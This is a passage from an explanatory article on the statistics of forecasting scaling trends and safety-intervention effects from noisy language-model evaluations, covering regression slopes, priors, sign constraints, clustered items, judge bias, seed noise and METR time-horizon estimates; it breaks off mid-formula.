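# Extrapolating scaling trends and intervention effects from noisy AI evaluation runs

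## The estimation problem and the ideas it needs

AI developers and outside evaluators test language models by running suites of prompts or tasks and scoring the results. An *evaluation run* is one execution of such a suite on one model under one setting. Its score carries random error because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, and because a different choice of prompts could have given a different average. Runs on large models are expensive, so an evaluator often has results for only a handful of models within some range of sizes or release dates. The decision usually concerns a model outside that range, such as a larger one or one due next year. To predict that model's results, the evaluator has to fit a trend to the existing ones and extend it.

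Most evaluators have a belief about the direction of a trend before they see the data. Larger models in a family tend to score higher on capability tests, and a safety technique that relies on a model following instructions might well work better on a model that follows them better. With four noisy points, such a belief can influence the forecast as much as the measurements do. This helps if the belief is sound, but there is too little data to correct it if it isn't.

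### Logarithms and log-odds

Model sizes range from under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a trillion or more, and the ratio between two sizes tends to matter more than the difference. Evaluators therefore plot the logarithm of size, or of training compute, on the horizontal axis. *Scale* means this logarithm, or sometimes the release date. In base 10, one unit of scale is a tenfold increase in size or compute.

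Scaling laws relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to its size, data and compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses the excess loss, which is the part above a floor that remains however much of a resource is added. If each tenfold increase in the resource cuts the excess loss by the same fraction, the relation is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line covers only a middle range, because the loss stays on a plateau when there is very little data and flattens out near the floor when there is a great deal.

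Many safety measurements are rates, such as the share of test conversations in which a model deceives the user. A straight line through rates will sooner or later pass below 0% or above 100%. The usual remedy is to model the *log-odds* (or logit) of the rate p:

log(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds here use the natural logarithm, so a rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 20% about −1.39, and a rate of 5% about −2.94. Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line in log-odds can be extended without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%. The same change in log-odds can mean different changes in percentage points, though. A fall of 0.7 roughly halves the odds, which takes a rate from 50% to about 33%, or from 5% to about 2.5%.

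### An invented example

Suppose a team has a training method meant to reduce an unwanted behaviour. The team tests four sizes of one model family, with and without the method. The *intervention effect* at each size is how much the method lowers the log-odds of the behaviour, so a positive number means the method helps. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Model size (parameters) | Scale x (log10 of billions) | Measured effect | Standard error |
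|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3.2 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 32 billion | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the behaviour shows up in 20% of tests without the method, an effect of 0.7 reduces that to 11%, and an effect of 0.4 reduces it to 14%. The standard error is the typical size of the random error. If the team repeated one of these measurements many times, about two thirds of the results would land within 0.3 of the true effect. The example also assumes that the errors at the four sizes are independent.

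The team believes the effect does not weaken with scale. It wants to know the effect at 1 trillion parameters, where x = 3. That is 1.5 units past the largest model tested, a distance equal to the width of the tested range.

### The effect and the trend in the effect

"We know which way this goes" can mean that the method helps, so the effect is above zero at every scale. It can also mean that the method helps at least as much on larger models, so the *trend in the effect*, its change per unit of scale, is zero or positive. The team's belief is about the trend, but people often justify such beliefs with reasons for thinking that the method helps.

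A method can help at every model size tested but help less as models grow. For example, it might halve the odds of bad behaviour in a small model but cut them by only a tenth in a large one. A method can also do harm in small models, perhaps by confusing them, and less harm in larger ones, so the effect is negative but the trend with size is positive.

The four effects in the invented data average 0.55, with a standard error of 0.15 (0.3 divided by the square root of 4), so the average is more than three standard errors above zero. Anyone who accepts the measurements should accept that the method helps, on average, between 1 and 32 billion parameters. But the same four numbers barely constrain the trend in the effect, as the fit below shows.

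Zhao and Ren describe a case from scaling-law theory in which a lead measured at one compute budget doesn't show whether the lead grows or shrinks with more compute. They compare an ordinary network with one that has the symmetries of the problem built into it. Under their assumptions, the ratio of the two networks' excess losses is a constant times compute raised to a power equal to the difference between their scaling exponents. The power alone determines how the lead changes with compute, but which network is ahead at a given budget also depends on the constant.

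Whether an effect weakens with scale also depends on the units. Suppose a method lowers the log-odds of bad behaviour by 0.55 at every model size, and the untreated rate falls from 20% in a family's small models to 5% in its large ones. The method then lowers the rate by 7.4 percentage points in the small models but only 2.1 in the large ones. The claim that an effect "does not weaken with scale" is therefore incomplete without units, and the team's claim is about log-odds.

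### Fitting the line

Linear regression treats each measurement as a point on a straight line plus random error:

effect = a + b·x + error

Here b is the *slope*, the change in the effect for one unit of scale, and a is the level at x = 0. Ordinary least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. It doesn't restrict the sign of b.

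The average scale is 0.75 and the average effect is 0.55, and the best-fit line always passes through that point. Measured from these averages, the four scales are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and the four effects are 0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.15. The products of each scale and its effect add up to −0.20, and the squares of these scales add up to 1.25. The slope is the first sum divided by the second, or −0.16.

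The trillion-parameter model lies 2.25 units from the centre, so the forecast effect is 0.55 − 0.16 × 2.25 = 0.19. That would reduce the rate of the behaviour from 20% without treatment to 17%. If the effect stayed constant at 0.55, the rate would fall to about 13%. A fit that forbids negative slopes gives the same constant effect on these data.

The fitted slope has the opposite sign from what the team expected. Before giving up its belief, the team should check the slope's standard error, which is 0.3 divided by the square root of 1.25, or 0.27. The slope is only a little more than half a standard error below zero. If the true slope were exactly zero and the team could repeat the exercise many times, half of the fitted slopes would be negative, and about 28% would be at least as negative as this one. Even if the team is right and the effect grows by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in size,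 about 35% of the repeats would give a negative slope.

The slope depends mostly on the two end points. If the measurement at 1 billion parameters had been 0.4 instead of 0.7, a shift of one standard error, the slope would be +0.02 and the forecast would be 0.52. Ordinary noise in a single evaluation run is therefore enough to flip the sign of the trend and change the forecast at 1 trillion parameters from "nearly useless" to "about as good as ever". Errors in the slope matter more the further the trend is extrapolated, and here each error of 0.1 shifts the forecast by 0.225. Zhao and Ren make the same point about loss forecasts, where uncertainty about the exponent adds uncertainty to the forecast in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the pilot runs.

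The standard error of 0.27 comes from the known error of each measurement. By default, many regression programs ignore those known errors and estimate the error from the scatter of the points around the line. The four points here lie very close to their line, which is mostly chance with so few points. Such a program would therefore report a standard error of only about 0.085, and the downward slope would look nearly twice as large as its error.

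### Intervals, priors and posteriors

An interval turns a standard error into a range. The common 95% version is

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

For the invented slope, the interval runs from −0.69 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with an effect that collapses well before 1 trillion parameters and with one that more than doubles by then. This range is a 95% *confidence interval*. If we built intervals this way from many repeated data sets, 95% of them would contain the true slope, a share statisticians call the *coverage*. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true slope lies in this particular range.

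To make a statement of that second kind, the team needs a *prior*, a probability distribution for the slope that it writes down before seeing the data. The prior is where a belief about direction can enter the calculation openly. Bayes' rule then combines it with the measurements:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible slope, the sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the *posterior* is the resulting distribution. A range containing 95% of the posterior is a 95% *credible interval*. If one accepts the line and the prior, one can say that the slope is in this range with probability 95%.

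Under a normal prior centred on zero, positive and negative slopes are equally likely. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.27, the same as the standard error of the fitted slope, the prior and the data get equal weight. The posterior mean is then −0.08, halfway between zero and the fitted slope, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.19. The forecast at 1 trillion parameters rises from 0.19 to 0.37. With this prior, the chance that the effect weakens with scale is about two in three, which is much less alarming than the fitted line alone suggested.

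The team could go further and use a *sign constraint*, a prior that gives no probability to negative slopes. The posterior will then give them no probability either, whatever the data are. Even a hundred precise measurements of a falling effect would push the estimated slope towards zero but not below it.

### The time horizon, a capability case

The best-known trend in AI evaluation comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task.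 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, which is a straight line in log-odds. With p for the chance of success on a task of human length t, and h for the horizon,

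log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, restate the model with the condition that β is above zero, so that longer tasks are always harder. They also point out that this step does not use release dates. The rise in horizons among newer models is therefore an empirical finding that the curve-fitting does not force.

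The trend comes from a second regression, in which Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date using ordinary least squares. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, so the upward direction of the trend was clear.

They trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon because all the models faced the same tasks. If those tasks happened to be easy for their length, every horizon came out too long, and an error that all the points share moves the line up or down without tilting it. In the invented example, the errors are independent, so they can tilt the line.

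METR also, in effect, used a prior by accident. Until March 2026, its software subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when fitting each curve, which is mathematically equivalent to giving β a normal prior centred on zero. This made every curve slightly too shallow. METR called the penalty a mistake and removed it, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The strongest models solve most of the suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours, so their results depend more on modelling assumptions and less on data.

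Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, illustrates the estimation problem with her own forecast. In January 2026 the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end was roughly the previous leader's level, and the high end was far above her 80th percentile for December. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quoted METR's David Rein as saying "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and concluded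 that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

If a model solves nearly every task in a suite, the suite cannot set an upper bound on the model's ability. The obvious remedy is to add more hard tasks. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

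## Measuring each point and its noise

Each effect in the invented data set has a standard error of 0.3, which the fit took as given. Suppose the team's suite contains 50 items, each a scenario in which a model might show the unwanted behaviour. At every model size, the team runs each item 10 times on the untreated model and 10 times on the treated one. At 1 billion parameters, the untreated model shows the behaviour in 100 of its 500 conversations (20%) and the treated model in 55 (11%), so the effect is 0.7. The standard error computed from these counts in the obvious way is 0.18, which is much too small.

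### Repeated attempts and related items

Some scenarios provoke the behaviour far more often than others, so ten attempts at the same scenario mostly give the same information. The usual standard error for a rate p, √(p(1 − p)/500), understates the noise because it assumes that all 500 conversations are independent. It gives 1.8 percentage points for the untreated model. In the extreme case, where each scenario triggers the behaviour either always or never, repeat attempts add no information and the team effectively has 50 results.

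Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

Var(average) = (B + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K the number of attempts on each. B is the variance of the items' long-run rates, and W is the variance of a single attempt around its own item's rate. Suppose the items' rates for the untreated model have a standard deviation of about 18 points, which makes B 0.032 and W 0.128. The standard error is then 3.0 points, the same as about 180 independent conversations would give. Unlimited attempts per item would lower it only to 2.5 points, because B/n does not depend on K, so the team would need more items to reduce it further.

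The team can estimate the standard error without knowing B and W beforehand. It averages the ten attempts on each item, then divides the standard deviation of the 50 averages by √50. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, doesn't help. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer on a true-or-false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At temperature zero the model gets each item either always right or always wrong, so W falls to zero but B triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

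Items also often come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The usual remedy is to treat each group as the unit. One way to do this is a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new data set from the old one with replacement and recomputes the result to see how much it varies. For agents that operate software, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes redrawing scenarios first, then the settings within each scenario, then the attempts, because redrawing only the attempts greatly understates the uncertainty. METR similarly redraws task families, then tasks, then attempts.

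The choice of items can affect a measurement more than anything else. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026, of which 34 were public. Removing the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model's high scores looked legitimate rather than the result of contamination. METR regards the choice of tasks as its largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

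Whether the error bar should include the item draw depends on what the team wants to forecast. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on exactly these items, from *generalized accuracy*, the performance on all items of the same kind. If the team only wants to predict the rate on these 50 scenarios, B drops out and the untreated model's standard error is 1.6 points. A claim about how a trillion-parameter model will behave with users needs the 3.0-point standard error, which includes B.

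### Comparing treated and untreated models

The team needs the error of a difference. With U and T for the untreated and treated measurements,

Var(U − T) = Var(U) + Var(T) − 2 Cov(U, T)

Dividing the standard error of a rate by p(1 − p) converts it to log-odds. The untreated model's standard error of 3.0 points becomes 0.19. If the same share of the treated model's variance lies between items, its standard error is 2.3 points, or 0.24 in log-odds. If the team had given the two models different items, the covariance would be zero and the effect's standard error would be 0.30.

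The 0.18 from the naive calculation is 40% below that. Underestimates this large seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

When both models are tested on the same items, a scenario that elicits the behavior in one tends to elicit it in the other, so much of the item noise cancels. If the items' rates in the two models have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the effect falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Without pairing, the team would need more than twice as many items to reach 0.20. The analysis has to keep the items matched to get this reduction, for example by using a bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios, each with all 20 of its conversations.

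Pairing also makes extra attempts more valuable. Going from 10 to 40 attempts per item would reduce the standard error from 0.20 to 0.15 with pairing, but only from 0.30 to 0.27 without it, because most of the noise left after pairing is attempt noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also found that attempt noise was usually larger than item noise in paired comparisons on real data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem can detect a difference between two models only if it is about 12 points or more. Either pairing or averaging over attempts lowers that threshold to 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang estimated that item noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, was about a sixth of the attempt noise. A treated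 model and its untreated twin are also closely related, so pairing will probably reduce the team's noise substantially, unless the method changes which scenarios cause trouble.

With 50 items, though, even a correctly built interval is only approximate. The formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many items follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that on small benchmarks these intervals usually understate the uncertainty dramatically. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations of small evaluations and also warns against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

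### The grader

A judge, often another language model, decides whether each conversation shows the behaviour. Suppose the judge flags 90% of conversations with the behaviour and 5% of those without it. True rates of 20% and 11% would then appear as 22% and 14.4%, and the effect would shrink from 0.70 to 0.52 in log-odds. Adding more items would reduce the noise in this estimate but wouldn't correct the bias.

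The shrinkage distorts a trend even more, because its size depends on how common the behaviour is. If the untreated rate in a larger model is 5% and the method still lowers the log-odds by 0.70, most of the flagged conversations are false alarms, and the measured effect is 0.28. The measured effect therefore falls by almost half from the smaller model to the larger one, although the true effect is constant. A team that believes the effect does not weaken with scale would see evidence against that belief that came entirely from the judge's errors.

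Even a judge that agrees closely with human graders can produce misleading significance tests. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores gave too many false positives, and for many numeric measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that an accurate judge adds little random noise, so a small systematic bias shows up as statistically significant. Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*: people label a random subset of the conversations, and the analyst uses those labels to estimate the judge's average error, correct the result for it, and account for the correction's uncertainty. His software does not compute statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. The team's subset should include treated and untreated conversations at every model size, since the judge's errors may differ among them.

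### Training runs and checkpoints

All the numbers so far come from one pair of trained models at each size. Training involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so a second run with a different random seed would give a somewhat different model. If the method did poorly at 32 billion parameters, the cause might be scale or an unlucky run. More testing of the same model can't separate the two, because it reduces only the measurement error and not the effect of the seed. The scatter of the four points around the fitted line gives some information about variation between seeds, but fitting the line uses two of the four degrees of freedom.

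Results can vary widely between seeds. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning that succeeded on 36% of its tasks with one seed and produced severely degenerate output with another. This is an extreme case, and fine-tuning a large model on ordinary examples may well give steadier results, but a team with one run per size can't tell whether it does.

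The team can measure the seed noise at small scales, where training takes little compute. Suppose it repeats the treatment five times at 1 billion parameters and finds that the effects differ with a standard deviation of 0.22, after subtracting the evaluation noise. The standard error for a single run is then √(0.20² + 0.22²), or 0.30, which is the value used in the invented data set. The seed noise therefore cancels the reduction in standard error from pairing. With five runs, the team can estimate a standard deviation only to within about a third, and it is assuming that the same 0.22 applies at 32 billion parameters.

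Scores also vary between saved checkpoints within a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on the science test ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. They also trained 20 extra models of that size, ten with different initializations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy across these runs tended to be noisy between late checkpoints too (R² of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoint noise can therefore help identify unstable benchmarks without training extra models. It doesn't give the size of the noise between runs, because the two can be strongly correlated even when one is several times larger than the other.

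They then asked whether noisy benchmarks are harder to forecast. They fitted scaling laws to small models, predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks, and compared each prediction error with how much the large model's score varied over its last 30 checkpoints. The correlation was 0.65, so this noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks. Four benchmarks had similar errors of 2 to 3% but different amounts of noise. When the large model's score varies by more than the error, a close forecast may be luck. Averaging over several late checkpoints improved the predictions, and an evaluator with access to the checkpoints can do this without more training.

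Wang points out that when a test is repeated over many checkpoints or seeds, the spread in scores doesn't include the noise from drawing the test items, because every repeat uses the same items.

### Modelling all the levels together

Instead of computing a separate correction for each source of noise, the team can fit one model that contains items, groups and attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's version is a software package for *hierarchical* Bayesian models, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe. In simplified form, the number of correct answers in group j follows

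correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j), with logit(p_j) = d_j and d_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Each group has its own level d_j, drawn from a shared distribution whose centre μ and spread σ the model estimates at the same time. The estimate for a group with little data therefore moves towards those of the other groups, while the estimate for a group with a lot of data stays near that group's own average. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

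Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Their hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44 to 49) and 84% on reasoning (83 to 85). A plain average over all the items is about 78%, because most of the items tested reasoning. The hierarchical model placed the overall level midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both.

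The shared distribution needs a prior for its spread. The paper used a half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, although the two domains were about 1.8 apart. The domain estimates hardly depend on this prior because each domain has thousands of items. If each group had only ten conversations, the prior would pull the estimates for quite different groups toward each other.

They treat two models' performance as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is also questionable, because a noisy evaluation produces a wide interval, which easily contains a narrow one, so less data would make equivalence easier to establish. The posterior for the difference in performance is a better basis for comparison, particularly with paired items.

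A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), compares plain confidence intervals, a bootstrap over items, a bootstrap over clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates varied considerably with the amount of data. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability counts in their favour but doesn't prove they are accurate, because a prior that pulls estimates towards a common value makes them more stable whether or not that value is right.

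NIST's publication takes a similar approach, using *generalized linear mixed models*. In the simplest case, the log-odds that model i answers item j correctly are the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and the difficulties come from a common distribution. Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the items, some of which an evaluator can check with the fitted model. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

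If the team uses a mixed model, the treatment coefficient is the change in log-odds on a given item. When items differ, this change is usually somewhat larger than the difference between the log-odds of the two average rates. Either definition works if the team uses the same one at all four sizes.

### Very few attempts

Expensive agentic tests may allow only a few attempts per item. A simple model for this case, the *beta-binomial*, assumes that the items' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that each item's number of successes is binomial given its rate. The fitted curve describes how much the rates vary across items, even when each item has too few attempts for a reliable estimate of its own rate.

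Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use this to estimate quantities such as the chance that a model succeeds in 60 attempts out of 60. If the model's true success rate on an item is 90%, that chance is about 0.2%, but someone who has seen five successes in five tries might put the rate at 100% and predict 60 out of 60. With five attempts per item on 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error for two such measures fell from 13.7 points with the naive method to 1.4 with a mixture of beta distributions. On small sets of competition mathematics problems, the error fell by roughly half or a little more. Direct counting was still better once the number of attempts reached the number in the measure, such as 60 for the chance of 60 successes out of 60.

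They also checked their intervals on 30 mathematics problems with five attempts each. The intervals contained the 80-attempt reference value for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. This was a fairly easy test, because the intervals allowed for a different draw of problems while the reference used the same 30.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, go down to between 0 and 31 outcomes in total. They give the success rate a beta prior with mean m that counts as much as two observations, so after s successes in n attempts the estimate is

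(2m + s) / (2 + n)

After 31 outcomes the prior has only 6% of the weight. In their tests over 79 pairs of AI system and benchmark, a prior mean m fitted to millions of public results did no better on average than m = 0.5. The method ignores differences between items, and they did not test the coverage of its intervals.

For a rare behaviour measured in log-odds, the remaining 6% can still matter. If the behaviour never appears in 31 conversations, the raw log-odds are minus infinity. A prior mean of 0.5 gives an estimated rate of 3.0% and log-odds of −3.5, while a prior mean of 0.1 gives 0.6% and −5.1. The difference of 1.6 in log-odds is larger than any effect in the invented data set. It is safer to keep the counts, 0 out of 31, and fit the regression to them directly.

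### Error in the yardstick

Error in time horizons also comes from measuring how long each task takes a person. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of people who completed the task, or a researcher's estimate if nobody did. It found that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4.

These errors make the strongest models' horizons too long. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are in that group partly because their times were overestimated, so a model that solves a "16-hour" task may have solved one that really takes eight. METR first tried capping all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. Capping would lower horizons even if the recorded times were accurate, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

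METR also used *simulation-extrapolation* (SIMEX), which estimates the damage from noise by adding more of it. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors to create 200 noisier data sets at each of several noise levels, and refitted the horizon on every one. It then fitted a curve for how the horizon changes with the amount of added noise λ:

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(c·λ)

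At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the noise already in the data. Extending the curve back to λ = −1 estimates the result for data with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The method extrapolates from the effect of adding noise to estimate the effect of removing it, and the result is rough. Adding as much noise as the data already had increased Opus 4.6's horizon by between 0 and 150%, and METR could not rule out any true correction between 0 and 60%.

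The correction was small for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise mainly raises the newest points and makes the trend line steeper. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated, a 36% downward correction to the latest model equals about 130 days of progress.

### What the regression needs

In the invented example, the same conversations gave four different standard errors, depending on the design and on what the team counted:

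| Calculation | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|
| All conversations independent | 0.18 |
| Items as the unit, different items for the two models | 0.30 |
| Items as the unit, same items for both models | 0.20 |
| Same items, with variation between training runs added | 0.30 |

Using 0.18 at every point would reduce the standard error of the fitted slope of −0.16 from 0.27 to 0.16, making the evidence that the effect weakens with scale look considerably stronger than it is.

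The most complete information to pass on about each point is a *likelihood*, which consists of the counts for every item and a model of how they arise, such as a beta-binomial or a mixed model with a term for the training run. This works for small samples and for behaviours that never appeared. An estimate with its standard error is usually enough if there are plenty of items and every rate is well away from 0 and 1.

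The regression also has to account for whether the points share items. The invented example assumes independent errors, which would require a fresh draw of 50 scenarios for each model size. If every model size were tested on the same scenarios, the errors would be correlated, and the team should pass on the covariances as well. Reusing scenarios is often better for measuring a slope because shared errors do not change it, as with the time horizons.

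A standard error doesn't capture bias from a judge or from task lengths, because that bias shifts the points in a particular direction. Where the team has human labels or repeated timings, it should correct the bias and include the correction's uncertainty in the trend fit. Otherwise, it should refit the trend under a few plausible sizes of the bias.

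## Deciding whether the direction is really known

The team with the four measured effects believes that the trend in the effect is zero or positive, but the best-fit slope is −0.16. A sign constraint would force the fitted slope to be zero or positive whatever the measurements are, so the team needs better grounds for the constraint than for an ordinary modelling assumption.

### What can justify a sign constraint

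The direction of a trend is most certain when it follows from mathematics. For example, the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts cannot fall as k grows, because an extra attempt never undoes a success. Few trends with model size are guaranteed in this way. A larger network that can imitate a smaller one exactly can in principle reach at least as low a loss on its training data, but training may not find the parameters that achieve this, and the guarantee doesn't extend to test scores.

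A mechanism is weaker evidence but more often available. Suppose the team's method trains models on written rules, and larger models tend to follow written rules better. That is a reason to expect the effect to grow with scale, but the mechanism has to hold at 1 trillion parameters as well as at 32 billion, and no opposing mechanism can outweigh it. For example, larger models might also find more ways to misbehave that the rules don't cover.

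People are better at judging simple relationships than regression coefficients. *Human Guided Linear Regression with Feature-Level Constraints* (Gress and Davidson, 2018) therefore suggests asking experts about one variable at a time, for example whether smoking shortens life. It warns that the sign can change once other variables enter the regression. Larger models are often also trained on more data and with newer recipes, so a direction that holds across releases may not hold for size alone.

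The third ground for trusting the direction is consistent results across independent model families. Models within a family share data and training methods, so each family counts as one result. If the direction in each family were a coin toss, four families would all go the predicted way one time in 16, but the team has tested only one family.

The team cannot justify a sign constraint with the same data it is about to fit. If an evaluator imposes the sign seen in the fit, the posterior will always exclude the opposite sign, even when the true slope is zero. Mulder (2026), in *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses*, recommends using new data to test any hypothesis that an analyst formed after exploring the old data. Hoping that an intervention works doesn't justify the constraint either, since the evaluation exists to find out whether it does.

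### Trends that changed direction

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won prizes. The organisers tested entries on models spanning five orders of magnitude in training compute, including private model series that entrants could not tune their tasks to. For most of the winning tasks, performance fell with scale in most of the series. There were also plausible mechanisms. For example, one task asks the model to repeat a sentence containing a typo, and larger models correct the typo more often, perhaps because they have learned more strongly what normal text looks like. The direction looked well established because it held across several model series and had a plausible mechanism.

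In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM family. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest, a difference of only 0.7 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Performance kept getting worse on just four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one.

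Wei and colleagues' speculative explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as copying a pattern that the instructions say to break. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor task instead of the real one, and large models can ignore the distractor. The direction also depended on the prompt, since adding one worked example turned the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat curves. But recovery was often partial, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also found that on a task where the model should ignore instructions hidden in its input, performance improved at first and then declined at larger scales.

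Those models are old, but reversals still occur. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that take images and text, from four families, on 29,386 questions. It counted a reversal whenever a smaller model beat a larger one from its family by at least five questions within a subtask. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), and in 9 of 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models of each family. Most of the affected curves went up and down rather than steadily down.

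Saxena and colleagues picked the cases from the same data they used to measure them, so some are noise. Only 133 of the 375 had a p-value below 0.05, even before correction for the number of comparisons. But 13 subtasks showed the pattern in at least three families, which is harder to attribute to chance. An upward trend is therefore a fairly safe assumption for a broad capability over a wide range of model sizes, but a less safe one from one model to the next. A local dip can count as error around a straight line with a non-negative slope, but not around a curve that must rise at every step.

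The same selection problem affects *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which lists 115 benchmark problems on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat larger ones by 28 points on average. If the same answers were used both to pick the problems and to measure the gap, the reported gap is larger than the true one.

Knowing a trend's direction for one kind of scale also doesn't establish it for another. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long models reason before answering. Performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, which had fallen as models got larger, barely fell with longer reasoning, but it did fall on some tasks built to test for this effect.

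*Double descent* is a reversal that follows from the mathematics of fitting. Take least-squares regression with n training examples and p independent, normally distributed features, and choose the smallest coefficients when several fits are perfect. Noise in the training data then adds an expected error, in multiples of the noise variance, of

p / (n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and n / (p − n − 1) when p > n + 1

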